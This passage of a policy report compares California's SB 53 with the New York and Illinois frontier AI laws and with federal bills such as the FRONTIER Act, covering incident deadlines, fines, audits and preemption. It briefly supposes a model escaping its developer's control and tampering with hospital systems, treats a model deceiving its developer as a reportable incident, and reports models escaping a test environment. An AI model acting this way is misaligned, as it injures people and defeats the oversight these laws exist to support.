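| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
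| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ownership statement and fee | No | Yes | Yes |
| General rulemaking power in the act | No | Yes | No |
| Bars local rules on frontier AI | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose a large frontier developer loses control of a model in 2027, and the model tampers with a hospital's systems and injures one patient. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March, the company has good reason to believe its model was responsible. Its engineers confirm this on Friday 5 March.

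The injury makes this a critical safety incident in all three states, assuming the model operates at least partly in New York. The company must report to DIGIT in New York, and to both the emergency agency and the Attorney General in Illinois, by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March, before its engineers are certain. It has until 16 March to report to California's Office of Emergency Services, or until 20 March if it "discovered" the incident only when it had confirmation. SB 53 does not define "discovered". If the model still threatens someone's life, all three states require the company to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering that danger.

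If the company reports to none of the three states, it faces a fine of up to $1 million in each, or $3 million in total. If it had already violated all three laws, the total could be $7 million. For a company that only just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, those sums are 0.6% and 1.4% of a year's revenue. A smaller frontier developer would have the same duty to report, but none of the laws sets a fine for a developer below the threshold. If the model had stolen files from the hospital without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer, the company would probably not have had to report to any of the three states.

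### A national standard or a patchwork?

Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard", because developers release their models nationwide. Axios had made much the same point about California and New York alone in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). By contrast, OpenAI and the trade groups warned that state laws would multiply and conflict. Cooley advises companies that a single compliance program is feasible if it allows for the differences between the laws.

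The laws differ but do not contradict one another. A company can write one framework, in the detail that New York requires, and publish it for all three states. It can report every incident within 72 hours, which also meets California's longer deadline. The audit reports that Illinois requires will be online, so people in every state can read them. The few companies that the laws cover will probably follow the strictest state's rule on each point. The remaining burden is mostly administrative. Companies must make separate filings and handle two sets of fees and ownership statements, and the three attorneys general might interpret the same words differently.

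The states could reduce some of the duplication by sharing the reports they receive. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes passing confidential reports between states through an existing platform for financial regulators. New York's law lets DIGIT send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. California and Illinois name only their own officials, state agencies and the federal government as recipients, so it is less clear that they could send reports to New York.

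The patchwork argument is stronger as a prediction. New York's office can add reporting duties that the other two states lack. If California's Legislature adopts the state advisers' recommendations, including the wider definition of an incident, California will depart from the text it supplied to the other two states. New York and Illinois would then have to amend their statutes to keep the definitions the same.

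## How has SB 53 figured in the federal debate?

Congress could prevent a patchwork by replacing all three state laws with one federal law. The leading House proposals of 2026 would do that, taking much of their text from SB 53. None had become law by early December 2026.

### The moratorium and Trump's order

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the technology policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the moratorium was originally ten years long but had been shortened to five before the vote. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restrict or regulate AI models, including SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The vote showed that senators rejected a broad ban with no federal safety rules to replace state laws, but not necessarily that they liked those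 laws.

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 state ones. Because an executive order can't repeal state laws, it directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" ones. S&P Global Market Intelligence reported that the list would guide the task force, and that states with laws on it could lose access to billions of dollars in broadband funding.

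The order names only one state law, Colorado's AI Act, as the law firm Baker Botts noted in JD Supra's *March 2026*. The order also directs the Commerce Department to look for laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" or that compel disclosures in possible violation of the First Amendment. SB 53 does not regulate models' outputs, but it is largely a disclosure law, so a federal challenge could well start with a First Amendment claim.

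The Justice Department created its task force on 9 January 2026. Commerce had until 11 March to publish its list, but the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, wrote in June that the list had not appeared. So by June neither the order nor a Commerce list had named SB 53, and there is no clear evidence that the Justice Department has sued over the law. A listing alone would not invalidate it. Baker Botts explained that this would require a lawsuit and a court injunction, which could take months or years, and that California's AI laws remained enforceable in the meantime. State officials were still applying SB 53 in August 2026.

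In his signing letter, Newsom offered to align California with federal standards that were at least as protective as SB 53, but Trump's order set no safety standards. Nine months after the order, Newsom directed state agencies to study ways to strengthen SB 53.

### What the House bills copy and change

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Trahan's office wrote in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would "federalize" SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. After seven weeks of comments, the two introduced a reworked version of the draft's frontier safety provisions on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

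Both texts keep SB 53's threshold of 10^26 computing operations. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and both require transparency reports for new models. They also define catastrophic risk by the same amounts of harm as SB 53, although the June draft did not require the harm to come from a single incident. They depart from California's law in other ways:

| | SB 53 | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (as introduced) |
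|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a framework | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Same | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Does a loss of control count as an incident if nobody is hurt? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does deceiving the developer count? | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No | Yes, on the same condition |
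| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Required outside checks | None | A licensed verifier, every six months | An annual audit, plus a licensed verifier for the very largest developers |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
| Protects whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts spending as well as revenue to determine which companies it covers, which addresses the problem New York's sponsors had raised about rich laboratories that earn little. A startup that has trained a frontier model, earned $60 million over three years and spent $1.5 billion on AI has only the lighter duties under SB 53, but the federal bill would make it publish a framework and hire an auditor. Conversely, a company that earns $600 million a year but spends $300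 million a year on AI has California's heaviest duties but would avoid the federal ones, because its three-year spending comes to only $900 million.

SB 53 counts theft of model weights or loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that requirement for both. California's July 2025 draft also had no such requirement for theft of weights.

The Hugging Face hack would probably have been reportable under the bill, since OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment. OpenAI could still have disputed this, because the bill does not define "loss of control". In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and cosponsor, cited an AI system that "broke out of its own developer's testing environment"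 that week. She said such incidents should not stay behind closed doors.

Read literally, the broader definition would require a company to report an incident in which an employee opened a file of model weights without permission, even if no harm resulted. But a regulator can ignore a trivial report more easily than it can find out about an incident that nobody reported.

SB 53 largely lets each company decide what goes in its framework. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks. The act would also require large developers to have an annual audit, much like the one in Illinois, to check whether they follow their own frameworks.

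Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization to judge whether their safety measures are good enough. The bill's test, whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, is vague. The bill leaves much of the method to the verifiers, who must get their plans approved before they receive a license. A verifier would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to respond to any recommended fixes, and the verifier would then have seven days to state whether the response is adequate. The sponsors narrowed this requirement from the June draft, which would have required a verifier for every large developer.

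**Emergency orders.** SB 53 gives California no power to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, without notice if the danger left no time for it, which would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only with a new finding of danger. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill would also bar other federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model on these grounds by a different route.

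The federal bill's daily fines look much heavier than California's penalties. A company that failed to publish its framework for 30 days could owe $30 million under the federal bill, but perhaps only $1 million under SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's analysis of the June draft suggested that a daily cap might instead be more lenient, since the state laws have no such cap and prosecutors might find several violations in one day. For a long-running failure, the federal fines are still likely to be higher.

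### How the bills would displace SB 53

The June draft would have imposed a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that Trahan's office listed SB 53 as a law to be "federalized" and other California laws as laws to be preempted, but that the bill made no such distinction. Either way, California could not have enforced SB 53.

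The FRONTIER Act replaced that clause with a narrower one. States could not adopt or enforce laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes the clause as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and gives SB 53 as the first example, although the word "new" could be read to spare laws already in force.

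The narrowing helped many state AI laws. For example, California's law on summaries of training data, which Trahan's office had expected the June draft to block, would probably survive the FRONTIER Act because it is not about catastrophic risk. But SB 53's position got worse, because the new clause has no expiry date.

Some of SB 53 might survive anyway. Its ban on retaliation against whistleblowers falls outside the three areas, although employees would gain little from being able to report violations of duties the state could no longer enforce. Emergency shutdowns also fall outside them, so California could argue that it was free to adopt the shutdown power its advisers recommended in November 2026, though a court might find that the power conflicted with the federal scheme. The advisers' proposals for stricter reporting and mandatory outside testing would be much less likely to survive.

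The clause also applies to more developers than the federal duties that would replace state law. It covers anyone who builds an AI model, including developers whose models fall below the federal computing threshold. A state could not require those developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, even though federal law would not require it either. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but could not lower it to cover powerful models that it misses.

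The timing is also a problem. The clause would apply as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. During that year, neither government could make a company publish one.

### A minimum or a maximum?

Much of the argument is over whether a federal law should be a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. For example, SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. If a federal law allowed more time, California could keep its shorter deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling.

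If Congress set a 72-hour reporting deadline as a floor, every company would have to report within 72 hours, but California could still require reports sooner, such as within the 48 hours its advisers proposed. The state could also leave SB 53 unchanged and let its Office of Emergency Services accept the federal report, as SB 53 already allows. If the 72-hour deadline were a ceiling, California could not set a shorter one. The FRONTIER Act, as its sponsors describe it, would go further by eliminating California's own reporting rule and limiting the state's attorney general to helping enforce the federal one.

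### The case for one national standard

Trahan and Obernolte argued that companies need a single set of rules, and Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasted their bill with a "fifty-state patchwork". Since the three state laws are compatible, their concern was more about the future than about the situation in 2026.

Federal expertise, which OpenAI stressed in 2025, is a better reason. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, up from $15 million. It would also be easier to oversee outside auditors and issue emergency orders from one place.

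Investors have also made a constitutional argument. Perault and Ramaswamy of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025) that Congress should govern the national AI market, while states should police harmful uses within their borders. They added that states are not entitled to take on Congress's role if it fails to act. On that view, California should not have passed SB 53 even without a federal law, because the act regulates how companies develop models.

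Anthropic had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same inaction when it endorsed SB 53. A year later it was promoting its own federal bill, and *Politico* published a leaked draft in October 2026. In the opinion piece *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that it could block stronger rules later. Any national standard carries this risk, because a weak one is worse than none if states cannot go beyond it.

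### The case for keeping state powers

Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the June draft's preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a state minimum standard into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but told Roll Call that it did not offer enough to justify overriding state laws.

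The FRONTIER Act won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the draft but called the new bill "the best proposal (so far)", according to a release from Trahan's office. *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a list of reactions the office compiled to show support, also includes reservations. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft but said important issues remained. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, still objected to the bill's preemption and its lack of a whistleblower channel.

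As written, the FRONTIER Act is stronger than SB 53 in most respects. It would arguably meet Newsom's condition of being at least as protective, except on whistleblowers. The best argument against preemption is therefore that the federal law would be harder to correct. SB 53's definition of an incident did not cover a serious hack that occurred within seven months of the law taking effect, and by November California had a plan to fix it. Only Congress could close a similar gap in the federal definition, because the Under Secretary's rulemaking powers do not extend to the definition.

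The sponsors' answer is to share enforcement with the states. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and sue companies under the federal law, so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure", as Trahan's office put it in June. This would help if federal officials did nothing, but it would help less if they brought a weak case, because a federal suit would pause a state's suit over the same violations.

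### The proposals of autumn 2026

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate bill. It would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge that in court. These provisions are closer to the vetoed SB 1047 than to SB 53. The draft would also override state AI laws, but the senators had published no text, so its exact effect on SB 53 was unknown.

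The FRONTIER Act was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to the legislation tracker LegiScan. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow.

Three other representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act the same day: Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah. Its familiar elements include safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. That would leave California free to keep and strengthen SB 53, though the sponsors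 were still collecting advice on the wording.

The pending federal bills have little time left, because any that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Control of Congress is also about to change, and the new leaders may take a different view of state laws.
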